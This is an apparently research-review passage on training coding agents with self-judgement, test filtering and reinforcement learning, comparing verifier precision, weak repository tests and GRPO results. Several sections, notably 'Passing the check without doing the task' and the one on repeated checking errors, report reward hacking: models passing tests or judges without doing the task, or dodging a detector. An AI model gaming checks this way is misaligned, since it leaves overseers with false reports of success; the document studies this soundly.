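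$$\text{precision} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

For a model that is right 40% of the time, this gives:

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | 47% | +7 |
| 80% | 20% | 73% | +33 |
| 20% | 5% | 73% | +33 |
| 40% | 60% | 31% | −9 |

A judge that accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate does not improve precision, however lenient or strict it is. The third and fourth judges do equally well because only the ratio of a to b affects precision. The fourth rejects four out of five correct answers, which requires more sampling but does not lower precision.

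The definition compares answers to the same question, so a judge can't meet it just by favouring easier questions. Suppose a model solves one task 90% of the time and another 10%, and the judge accepts every answer to the first and none to the second. The accepted answers are 90% correct, compared with 50% before filtering. But the model would then be training on all its answers to the first task, right and wrong, which teaches it nothing on average.

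Song and colleagues had base models from several families write 128 answers to each question and judge each answer once. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any way of asking for the judgement. On trivia questions, even a 72-billion-parameter model, which answered 41% correctly, had a gap below one point, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points, but the smaller models in its family had almost none. Checking a completed sudoku is in principle easier than solving one, but that doesn't guarantee that a given model can do it.

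The gap also shrinks over repeated rounds of training. When Song and colleagues trained models on grade-school mathematics, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to find a correct answer in a large number of attempts. The researchers suggest that the judge fails to recognise rare correct answers, so the model converges on wrong ones. If so, a model that judges its own answers would stall even on tasks it can sometimes solve.

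### Self-judged training on logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model loses by relying on its own judgement. In the puzzles it used, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which. Each puzzle has a single solution, so the researchers could run the same training with the model's judgements and with the true labels.

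Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged every answer 16 times. In the first round, an answer counted as correct or incorrect if at least 60% of the judgements agreed. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers with direct preference optimisation, so this was not plain imitation. They trained it on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with two to eight:

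| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One self-judged round | 40.7% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 43.3% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 44.1% |
| One round with true labels | 46.6% |
| One self-judged round, then one with true labels | 53.2% |
| Two self-judged rounds, then one with true labels | 52.6% |

Three self-judged rounds achieved less than one round with true labels, even though the table gives each self-judged result at the best of several judging thresholds. Yet a self-judged first round prepared the model well for a round with true labels. In a variant where the second round used harder puzzles, this sequence reached 53.3%, the same as two rounds with true labels. The opposite order reached only 45.4% to 48.0%. Self-judged training seems to have produced the easy improvements and then stopped helping.

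The model was a surprisingly poor judge, given the gain its judgements produced. In a sample of 100 answers, half of them correct, the untrained model accepted 26 of the 50 correct answers and 21 of the 50 wrong ones. If accepted and rejected answers from this sample were paired at random, about 30% of the pairs would favour a correct answer over a wrong one and 20% would do the reverse. Over many pairs, even that slight imbalance trains the model towards correct answers, though the sample is too small to measure the imbalance well. After one round of training, the model accepted 31 correct answers and only nine wrong ones, so its judgement had probably improved too.

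A larger model came much closer to the result that true labels gave. Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 51.1% with the same method, and to 52.8% when it also wrote feedback on answers it judged wrong and revised them for up to four rounds. One round with true labels raised it to 53.6%, but apparently without revision, so the small gap between the two results may overstate how well the model judges answers. The 1-billion-parameter version gained nothing from revision and at most 0.6 points from judging alone, whereas true labels raised it from 7.8% to 12.5%.

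Self-judged training did not widen the range of puzzles the 4-billion-parameter model could solve. With 32 attempts per puzzle, it solved 78.0% before training and 78.8% after three rounds. The judge helped the model choose among answers it could already produce, as the theory of sharpening predicts.

A model may not get better at judging answers as it gets better at producing them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and then had them judge another model's solutions. Judging accuracy barely changed for the smallest model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the middle one, and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% for the largest. When the models were instead trained only to judge their own answers, all three became better judges and solved about as many problems as the models trained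 to solve them. But this training used true labels, so it still needed an outside check.

### Judging code without running it

Lee and Liang tested self-judgement on programming. Their method, Self-Verified Distillation, starts from 9,168 coding questions without solutions. In the main version, the model writes eight solutions to each question and puts every solution through three checks. It first guesses the question from the solution alone and compares its guess with the real question. It then looks for factual or logical errors, and finally decides whether the solution is complete and correct. Each check runs five times, and a solution must pass every time. Lee and Liang fine-tuned the model on the first accepted solution to each question and never ran the code during this process.

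| Model | Training data | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Self-judged | 9.0 → 11.3 | 10.1 → 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-judged | 45.1 → 49.0 | 37.5 → 41.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Unfiltered | 45.1 → 43.0 | 37.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-judged | 38.6 → 42.8 | 32.4 → 38.2 |

The headline gain of 8.3 points in coding for the 4-billion-parameter model is the sum of the gains on the two test sets, which average about 4.2 points. The comparison with unfiltered data is more informative than the gain itself. Because both runs used the same training recipe, it suggests that the improvement came from the judgements and not from fine-tuning alone.

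Repeated judging seems to have helped more than extra solutions. With one solution per question and three repetitions of each check, the same model reached 49.3% and 41.4%, about as good as the full method. With four solutions and no repetition, it scored 44.8% and 35.2%, slightly below its starting scores. Results for the settings in between don't follow a smooth pattern, so some of these differences are probably noise. The 8-billion-parameter model also started well below the smaller one, which is odd for two models from the same family. Something in the test set-up may have held it back, and part of its gain could come from overcoming that.

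These experiments show that a model can improve its programs without an interpreter or a test suite. They don't show that it can judge a patch to a large repository, where a mistake may depend on code in a file it never opened. Developers also have little reason to avoid running the code when they can.

### A strict test and a lenient one

Zhou and colleagues compared two checks that run the code, in the game-writing experiment that began with 111 reference projects. The strict check passes a project only if the game engine launches it without errors reading its scripts or loading its files. The lenient check only requires the engine to open the project and quit, which it can often do even when broken scripts never load. The lenient check accepted 887 of the 888 projects that the 14-billion-parameter model wrote for the training tasks, and the strict check accepted 73.

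With the strict test, the share of the model's projects that launched cleanly on unseen tasks rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% over three rounds. Three repetitions with different random seeds averaged 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%. The researchers then repeated the first round with the lenient test, again using 67 new projects. Of these, 54 failed the strict test, and the resulting model scored 8.6%, no better than before the round.

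Projects that pass the same test can still differ in value as training data. When the researchers replaced the 67 strict passes with 67 from a later, better model, without covering more tasks, the model trained on them reached 22.4% instead of 13.6%. The number of projects mattered less, since training on only eight passing projects was enough to reach 11.3%.

The starting score of 8.8% was measured after training on the reference projects, so the experiment shows how far a strict test can extend a small set of trusted examples.

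### Which errors cost the most?

Launching without an error is a weak check, so Zhou and colleagues also tested a check on correctness. They used introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises with hidden tests. After brief training on 300 reference solutions, Qwen3-4B solved 20.4% of 470 unseen problems. They then trained it on 1,300 of its own solutions, chosen in one of three ways. Solutions that passed every test raised its score to 25.5%. Solutions that passed at least half of the tests, but not all, raised it to 22.5%. Solutions that were valid code but failed at least one test left it at 20.3%, and reduced the share of problems it could solve in eight attempts from 41.5% to 38.3%.

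They next varied the share of correct solutions directly, while fixing the problems and the number of solutions. Averaged over 23 training runs for each share, the gains were almost proportional to precision:

| Correct share of the model's solutions | Gain in points | Gain if exactly proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
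| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

There is no sign that a check must reach some threshold before it becomes useful. Improving the check also keeps helping all the way to 100%, since even the step from 87.5% to 100% added about a point.

In a separate comparison, adding 236 wrong solutions to a set of 708 correct ones lowered the trained model's score by 1.27 points. This suggests that wrong solutions do some harm beyond taking places that correct ones could have filled, which might be all that explains the proportional pattern.

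A check can also err by rejecting correct solutions. To compare the two errors, Zhou and colleagues collected 48 attempts at each problem and built training sets of 944 solutions, with each problem contributing the same number to every set. Replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with wrong ones lowered performance by 1.58 points. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions from the selection and filling the set from the rest reduced it by 0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. This is because a stricter check accepts fewer solutions without lowering the share that are correct, as the fourth judge in the earlier table illustrates. This asymmetry applies to imitation, and the same researchers found a different pattern when the check supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

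This experiment gives limited evidence about strict checks because every problem kept its full number of training solutions. In ordinary self-training, a strict check could easily remove some problems altogether. Suppose that a check rejects three quarters of correct attempts and that an agent makes ten attempts per task. If the agent solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of at least one accepted success falls only from almost 100% to 92%. If it solves a task 5% of the time, the chance falls from 40% to 12%. An overly strict check therefore worsens the bias towards easy tasks unless developers sample more.

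The benefit of more sampling depends on the check. When Zhou and colleagues raised the number of attempts per APPS problem from eight to 32, the model trained on full passes gained another 1.62 points, while the model trained on partial passes gained 0.31, which could be chance. Training on full passes from eight attempts also beat training on partial passes from 32 by 1.78 points, with a quarter of the sampling and testing.

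### Tests that accept wrong repairs

Coding agents usually train on tasks with tests written by human developers, and these tests are less strict than they look. Developers write a test to confirm their own fix and may not think of how someone else's could fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a function called PolyFit, which fits a curve to points and had to handle missing values. An agent's patch deleted the missing values from the lists of x-coordinates and y-coordinates separately.

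Suppose three points have x-values of 1, missing and 3, and y-values of 2, 4 and missing. Only the first point is complete. The patch reduces the x-values to 1 and 3 and the y-values to 2 and 4, so it fits the curve to a point, (3, 4), that was never in the data. The patch passed because the project's test covered only the case where x and y were both missing.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) divides such weaknesses into two types. Some tests never run the code that the patch affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. To find the second type, the project generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. It also tries to keep the new tests from depending on details of the original repair, because a correct patch may work differently.

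Estimates of how many wrong patches pass vary with the agents and the benchmark. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. It also cites a manual review of 251 patches written by an early GPT-4 agent, which found that 12.75% of them were wrong but passed. The errors cluster in certain tasks. *UTBoost* (2025), which generates additional tests, found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. On those tasks, its new tests rejected 92 of 584 passing patches in Verified (about 16%) and 170 of 599 in Lite (about 28%).

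If the proportional rule from APPS carried over to repositories, a precision of about 92% would cost less than a tenth of the gain from filtered cloning. Weak tests alone would then be an unlikely explanation for agents that gain only a point or two. But precision depends on the agent as well as on the tests. Suppose that a test suite accepts every correct patch and 5% of the wrong ones, and that an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a task:

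| Correct attempts | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 95% |
| 5% | 50 | 48 | 51% |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 17% |

Tests that are reliable enough for an easy task let through mostly wrong patches on a very hard one. Methods that favour hard tasks, by capping the number of solutions per task or giving rarely solved tasks more weight, therefore also give more weight to false passes. Nobody seems to have measured how precision varies with difficulty in an agent's training data. Weak tests seem to be concentrated in a minority of tasks, so the problem may be severe on a few hard tasks and absent from most.

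### Passing the check without doing the task

The PolyFit patch was presumably a real attempt to fix the bug. An agent can also pass by exploiting the check, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can write code that returns the expected output only for the inputs in a test. Filtering can't separate these exploits from real fixes, so filtered cloning amplifies both equally. Suppose an agent repairs a bug in 4% of its attempts, exploits the check in 1%, and fails in the rest. If it learned to reproduce its passing attempts perfectly, its measured pass rate would be 100%, but it would be exploiting the check 20% of the time.

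Hidden tests, such as those in SWE-bench, make deliberate exploitation harder. A check that scores surface features is easier to exploit. Zhou and colleagues examined the official judge of their game benchmark, a model that looks at the running game and grades it. Replacing plain coloured shapes with real artwork raised the art score by 80% without changing the game's code. Randomly chosen artwork raised the score as much as artwork selected for the game.

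The researchers' own launch test is also easy to pass without doing the task. They wrote a single trivial project and submitted it for all 25 unseen tasks. It launched every time, but a separate model that compared projects with their briefs found that it met none of the briefs, while the reference projects met 19.

The trained model did not end up writing only such empty projects. The number that both launched and met their brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts over the three rounds. But the launch rate rose faster. Dividing one rate by the other shows that the share of launching projects that met their brief fell from about 57% before training to 34% afterwards. In the last round, the model launched 11 more projects per 100 attempts, but only two more met their brief. The additional projects may have been for harder briefs. Even so, the launch test had become a poorer measure of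 success, and a fourth round would probably have needed a stricter check.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep improving the check too. The team tried test suites, written grading criteria, users' responses and separate agents as checks on coding agents. It reports that checks designed for a specific weakness can suppress reward hacking. There is still little direct evidence on how often filtered cloning, as opposed to reinforcement learning, teaches agents to exploit tests.

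### When strict tests discard useful data

A stricter check is not always better. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that repository tests can accept wrong repairs and can also reject correct ones that differ from the repair the tests were written for. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and Pro found many tests that can reject correct repairs in this way. On tasks with such tests, further sampling mostly collects lucky guesses and memorised patches.

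The same problem is worse when a model writes the tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates model-written tests on 619 repository tasks, measuring both whether they accept correct patches and whether they reject wrong ones. It needs both measures because a test that always fails would reject every wrong patch, but it would also reject every correct one.

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of using model-written tests to select the programs a model trains on. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on selected solutions from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that also wrote the problems and tests. This was distillation, not self-training, but the selection step works the same way. They held the amount of data at 70,000 solutions in most comparisons.

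Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by about three points. Requiring three or four produced a worse model than requiring two. The stricter filters had removed disproportionately many hard problems, and another experiment suggests how much that can hurt. A model trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored six points higher than one trained on 20% hard and 40% easy, although solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests.

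In most of the programming languages, accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests produced better models than requiring solutions to pass every test. On a difficult benchmark, the effect depended on the quality of the tests. Lowering the required pass rate to 70% reduced the score by half a point with simple tests, but raised it by about a point with tests that the teacher had designed to probe edge cases.

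A review by human programmers explains why. They examined the simple tests for 300 solutions and considered only 21% of the test suites both correct and complete. Of the solutions that had failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests the programmers wrote themselves. Human-written tests can miss errors too, so some of those solutions may still have been wrong. But the results of the two sets of tests agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Such a filter accepts correct and wrong programs at similar rates, so by the formula for precision, it can't raise the share of correct programs much.

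When tests are this poor, a model's opinion of the code may be no worse a check. Gureja and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose solutions without running them. Models trained on these solutions did about as well as those trained on solutions selected by the better tests. Only about a third of the chosen solutions were the same, so the two kinds of check seem to catch different errors. Song and colleagues found that requiring two different kinds of self-judgement to agree often worked better than using either alone. For one of their small models, the gap was 5.3 points with one kind, 2.8 with the other and 7.7 with both.

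Two differences between the studies explain why these findings appear to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that programs passing every test were better to train on than programs passing only some, and that rejecting correct solutions did almost no harm. First, a program that failed a test in the APPS experiments was nearly always wrong, so lowering the threshold let in wrong programs. Many of the programs that failed DeepSeek-V3's tests were apparently correct, and a lower threshold kept them. Second, Zhou and colleagues fixed the number of solutions from each problem, whereas the stricter filters in the other study changed which problems the model saw.

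In both studies, correct code made better training data when the problems were held constant. Gureja and colleagues took about 41,000 problems, each with one solution that did well on its tests and one that failed nearly all of them. Training on the better solutions gave a score three points higher than training on the others.

The right response when a coding agent's patches fail the tests therefore depends on why they fail. If the tests are sound, developers should accept only patches that pass every test and have the agent make more attempts at tasks it rarely solves. If the tests reject correct patches, more attempts won't solve the problem, and accepting patches that pass only some of the tests would also let in broken ones. Correcting the tests avoids that trade-off. It takes human effort or a capable model, but each corrected task can supply better training data in every later round.

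## Does reinforcement learning get more out of the same attempts?

Reinforcement learning has raised some coding agents' scores much further than filtered cloning has. Golubev and colleagues brought their agent to about 20% on SWE-bench Verified with filtered cloning, then to 39.0% with reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning phase also used more attempts, so these scores don't show that the agent learned more from each attempt. The best-controlled comparison uses counting puzzles, and reinforcement learning did clearly better on them.

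### How failures count

Most of these experiments use some version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The agent makes a group of attempts at one task, and attempt i earns a reward r_i, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \delta}$$

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token that the agent wrote in the attempt gets this number as its weight. A positive weight makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

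With two passes in eight attempts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass therefore gets a weight of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. Other results give these weights:

| Passes in eight attempts | Weight of each pass | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
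| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer result always gets the larger weight. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the group.

Failures add less new information than one might expect. In the earlier example where only option A works, imitating the passes pushes the model towards A by 0.24 on average. Pushing it away from the failures instead moves it towards A by the same average amount, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The two averages always match at the first update, because equal pushes towards all of a model's samples cancel out on average.

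Using both passing and failing attempts mainly reduces noise. When all eight attempts pass, GRPO doesn't change the model, but filtered cloning still trains it to imitate them, which moves it towards whichever solutions it happened to write.

A bigger difference appears after the first few updates. Filtered cloning keeps imitating the same successes until the round ends, whereas reinforcement learning soon discards its attempts and generates new ones with the updated model. The agent then stops learning from tasks it has mastered and starts learning from tasks it has just begun to solve.

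GRPO limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model, to keep training on failures stable. In their first stage, Golubev and colleagues stopped raising a token's probability once it reached 1.3 times its value when the attempt was sampled, and stopped lowering it once it fell to 0.8 times that value.

### Results on real repositories

Golubev and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops groups of attempts that give no training signal and allows larger increases in probability than decreases. In each of more than 100 iterations, the agent made ten attempts at each of 100 to 300 tasks. For the second stage, they left out tasks the agent had never solved and those it already solved about two-thirds of the time.

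| | After filtered cloning | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 7,249 | 7,249 | 2,028 |
| Context length in tokens | 65,000 | 65,000 | 131,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | 20.5% | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, pass@10 | 43.0% | 54.6% | 58.4% |
| New tasks from May, pass@1 | 22.5% | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| New tasks from June, pass@1 | 21.0% | 31.2% | 31.7% |

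The first stage brought most of the gain, which carried over to newer tasks outside the training set. The second stage's benefit is less certain, because it added 3.3 points on Verified but made no clear difference on the newer tasks. Some of the 3.3 points may also come from context length, since the researchers tested the final agent with the longer context and the earlier one with the shorter.

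The reinforcement learning used over 100,000 attempts in total, compared with about 72,000 for the filtered cloning. It also penalized long attempts. In the first stage, the penalty grew from zero at ten turns to a full point at 40, so a repair that took all 40 turns scored no higher than a quick failure.

The method was sensitive to how the agent sampled its attempts. Midway through training, a software update started excluding unlikely tokens. Scores rose at first but fell after five to ten iterations, because the attempts were no longer sampled from the probabilities that the training formula assumes. Performance recovered once the researchers restored the original sampling.

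Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports similar gains without a filtered-cloning stage. Qwen3-32B trained on 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of repository tasks with tests, for 200 steps of 512 attempts each. Six days of training on 64 GPUs raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42.2%. The report's headline figure of 59% also uses separate verifiers to choose the best of 16 attempts.

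The two teams disagree about attempts that run out of time or space. Together AI excluded them from training because an agent can stumble on a correct patch and then edit random files. In its tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, excluding them prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Golubev and colleagues warn that such attempts are often stuck in loops, and that an agent may loop more if training never penalises looping. Counting every unfinished attempt as a failure might address both concerns.

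*Orchard* (2026) raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 61.4% to 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified with reinforcement learning, apparently without teacher trajectories, which is one of the strongest open results of 2026. The 7.7-point gain is smaller than those in the 2025 experiments, but much larger than the gain Wei and colleagues could attribute to filtered cloning of the same model, which was at most 1.4 points. However, Wei and colleagues' agent also reached 69.1% without any training, through changes to its scaffold.

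Other runs may have gained much less. In *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B scored 44.6% on the same benchmark after one pass of GRPO over R2E-Gym. Light and colleagues measured 44.2% for that model before training, though possibly in a different scaffold.

### A comparison with equal numbers of attempts

Nobody seems to have compared filtered cloning with reinforcement learning on a coding agent using the same tasks, attempts and compute. The closest comparison is in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles. A puzzle might ask for the median of the even numbers between 10 and 60 after reversing their digits. Each method trained on 100 puzzles, with 19,200 attempts in total. Chaudhry tried nine settings for filtered cloning on each set of puzzles and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of the cloning probably doesn't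 explain the result.

The original model solved 67.3% of 300 test puzzles. After training, the averages over three runs were:

| Training puzzles | Filtered cloning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Only those the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

In the last row, GRPO had more attempts than filtered cloning, but its lead was similar in the rows where both had the same number. The two methods used different amounts of compute even when they had equal attempts. On the mixed puzzles, GRPO trained on 23.0 million tokens and filtered cloning on 15.9 million. On the easy puzzles, filtered cloning trained on nearly four times as many tokens as GRPO and still did worse.

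GRPO's advantage came mainly from hard puzzles. The model trained with GRPO on mixed data solved 58.0% of the hard test puzzles, compared with 29.0% for the original model and no more than 29.7% for any version of filtered cloning. However, Chaudhry did not cap the number of successes per puzzle, so only 595 of the 7,961 successes in the mixed data came from hard puzzles. A cap might have reduced GRPO's lead.

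Fresh samples explain some of the 10.9-point gap. When Chaudhry ran three rounds of filtered cloning on the puzzles that the model sometimes solved, its score rose by 3.2 points to 70.1%. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times. Chaudhry also cites a 2025 study by Xiong and colleagues in which training on successes alone came close to GRPO when the current model supplied new samples at every iteration. Resampling may therefore matter more than learning from failures, but no experiment on coding agents has tested the two effects separately.

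As in much of the earlier evidence, the training made the model more reliable but didn't let it solve more puzzles. With 64 attempts per puzzle, the original model solved 98% of the 100 test puzzles and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

### When tests fail correct work

If a test wrongly rejects a correct attempt, filtered cloning loses one example, which is usually replaceable, whereas reinforcement learning with GRPO gives the attempt a negative weight and so trains the model to avoid that solution.

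Suppose that a test accepts a share a of correct attempts and a share b of wrong ones, and that its errors are random. An agent with a true success rate of P then appears to succeed at a rate of

$$aP + b(1-P) = b + (a-b)P$$

A small improvement in P therefore changes the reward by only a − b times as much. Precision depends on the ratio of a to b, so a test that accepts 80% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones is no better for filtered cloning than one that accepts 20% and 5%. Reinforcement learning gets a much weaker signal from the second test, because its two acceptance rates differ by only 15 points, compared with 60 for the first. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that GRPO will still reach full accuracy as long as the difference is positive, but more slowly when the signal is weaker.

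Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of error with the same difference, 75 points. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 50 programming problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, using groups of eight attempts. In one version the check rejected a quarter of the correct programs, and in another it accepted a quarter of the wrong ones. An error-free check then measured how many of the model's own attempts were really correct. The results are averages over eight runs:

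| Check used for the reward | Groups with no signal | Attempts really correct |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 48.8% | 69.6% |
| Accepts a quarter of wrong programs | 36.7% | 62.9% |
| Rejects a quarter of correct programs | 14.1% | 60.8% |

Nearly half of the groups produced no training signal when the check made no errors. Wrong rejections cut that share to 14.1%, but the additional signal was harmful. If all eight programs in a group are correct, an accurate check leaves the model unchanged. If the check wrongly rejects one of them, that program gets a weight of −2.65, the largest in magnitude that a group of eight can produce. With a quarter of correct programs rejected, about 90% of all-correct groups would contain at least one wrong rejection.

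Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions had done no measurable harm in the same researchers' filtered-cloning experiment. The GRPO experiment, however, is inconclusive on unseen problems. Wrong rejections lowered the score by 1.9 points more than wrong acceptances did, but the uncertainty interval runs from 5.1 points more to 1.0 point less.

The choice of problems also limits how far the experiment applies to coding agents. On hard tasks, an agent will mostly produce groups in which every attempt is wrong. If only one wrong patch in such a group of eight passes the tests, it gets a weight of +2.65. If the tests accept 5% of wrong patches, about a third of these groups will contain a patch that passes. Weak tests are therefore probably more dangerous on hard repository tasks than Zhou and colleagues' results suggest.

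A test that accepts everything is less of a problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found two tasks, out of 400 from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests pass with an empty patch. In GRPO, a task whose tests accept every attempt would waste compute without changing the model, while filtered cloning would train the model to imitate all of the attempts.

### Random errors and repeated ones

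Reinforcement learning can tolerate a lot of random error in test results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of attempts. Reversing a fraction p of the groups shrinks the average advantage to 1 − 2p of its normal size, so reversing 30% of them still leaves 40% of the advantage.

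With accurate results, the share of tests that the model's programs passed rose from 49% to 89%. The final score stayed within one point of this with up to 20% noise, fell by two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. Scores varied enough between training runs that the true loss at 20% noise could be almost three points, and testing on only 90 problems adds uncertainty. Some of the improvement may come from formatting, because a penalty for badly formatted answers stayed accurate throughout.

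Errors in individual attempts seemed to lower scores more than errors that affected whole groups. At 10% noise, the best score averaged 86.4% when Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual attempts and 89.1% when they reversed the results of whole groups, compared with 90.0% without noise.

Both kinds of noise changed each time the model returned to a problem, so the errors could average out. The errors in a real test suite stay the same each time. If the suite never checks for missing values, it will accept every patch that mishandles them, and the agent can learn to write more such patches.

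Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that judged the code without running it. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was only 70.4%, and scores later fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Each result comes from one run, but the second looks like a model learning to write code that the judge approves rather than code that passes the tests.

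*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated checking errors using arithmetic problems with known answers. When the check accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the model learned to use the word, and its accuracy rose but levelled off too low. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The model had learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output.

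A check's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. A check that accepted answers slightly off in either direction made accuracy level off early. One that accepted them on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors initially but produced a worse model, probably because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

Repeated wrong rejections were much less harmful, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. One check rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Accuracy improved more slowly in both cases but did not collapse.

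This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues. They rejected a random quarter of correct programs, so the model had no trigger to avoid, and longer training might have shown that the rejections only delayed learning. Repository tests can be worse than either experiment if they require details that the issue never mentions. Such tests fail every correct repair that lacks those details, and an agent can't learn them in advance.

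Egashira and colleagues found that checking against the true answers at one step in ten mostly repaired training runs that had levelled off, but they needed to do so at every second step to prevent a collapse.

### Getting the first successes

Reinforcement learning has the same trouble as filtered cloning with tasks the agent never solves. Together AI also trained on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, another collection of repository tasks, but saw little improvement. Many groups of attempts at the same task contained no success.

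More attempts per task can help by making at least one success more likely. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes agent training with 64 attempts per task, each with up to 200 turns. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, its chance of at least one success is 34% with eight attempts and 96% with 64. At a success rate of 1%, the chance rises from 8% to 47%.

But larger groups also produce more wrong patches that pass the tests. At a 1% success rate, tests that accept 5% of wrong patches will pass about five wrong patches for every correct one, and GRPO gives both the same positive weight. The tests on the hardest tasks therefore need the most careful checking. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* puts the cost of auditing a task with language models at $1.30 or more. At that price, auditing all 4,500 DeepSWE tasks would cost at least $5,850, on top of a training run that took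 about 9,200 GPU-hours.

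## What does a stronger teacher add?

In published experiments, training with a stronger teacher has often raised coding agents' scores far more than training on their own successful attempts. A teacher's trajectories can include solutions to tasks that the student never solves, and can show working habits that the student may lack, such as testing an edit before submitting it. A teacher that shares its token probabilities can also score every token the student writes, whereas a test suite gives one result per attempt. But the most capable model isn't always the best teacher, and the developer of a frontier model has no stronger one to use.

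### Solutions and working habits

When an agent never solves a task, training on its own successes can help with that task only if what it learns from other tasks carries over. A single successful trajectory from a teacher gives the agent an example to imitate.

Pan and colleagues collected 491 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude on 294 SWE-Gym tasks. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on them raised its score on SWE-bench Lite from 3.0% to 15.3%. The table gives percentages on SWE-bench Verified for three model sizes. An attempt counts as a loop if the agent repeats the same action three times in a row.

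| Model | Loops | Empty patches | Tasks solved | Solved, among attempts with an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39.6 → 21.0 | 45.8 → 33.8 | 1.8 → 10.6 | 3.3 → 16.0 |
| 14B | 32.1 → 21.3 | 44.9 → 14.5 | 4.0 → 16.4 | 7.3 → 19.2 |
| 32B | 29.4 → 23.8 | 9.5 → 13.8 | 7.0 → 20.6 | 7.7 → 23.9 |

Looping fell for all three models on Verified, but on Lite it rose slightly for the largest, from 16.7% to 18.1%. The largest model's patches worked about three times as often as before. Fewer loops can't explain most of its gain, and neither can more frequent editing, because it left the code unchanged more often than before. When the MoatlessTools agents trained on their own successes, they submitted more patches, but a smaller share worked. The comparison is rough because the scaffolds differ, but it suggests that the teachers improved the repairs themselves.

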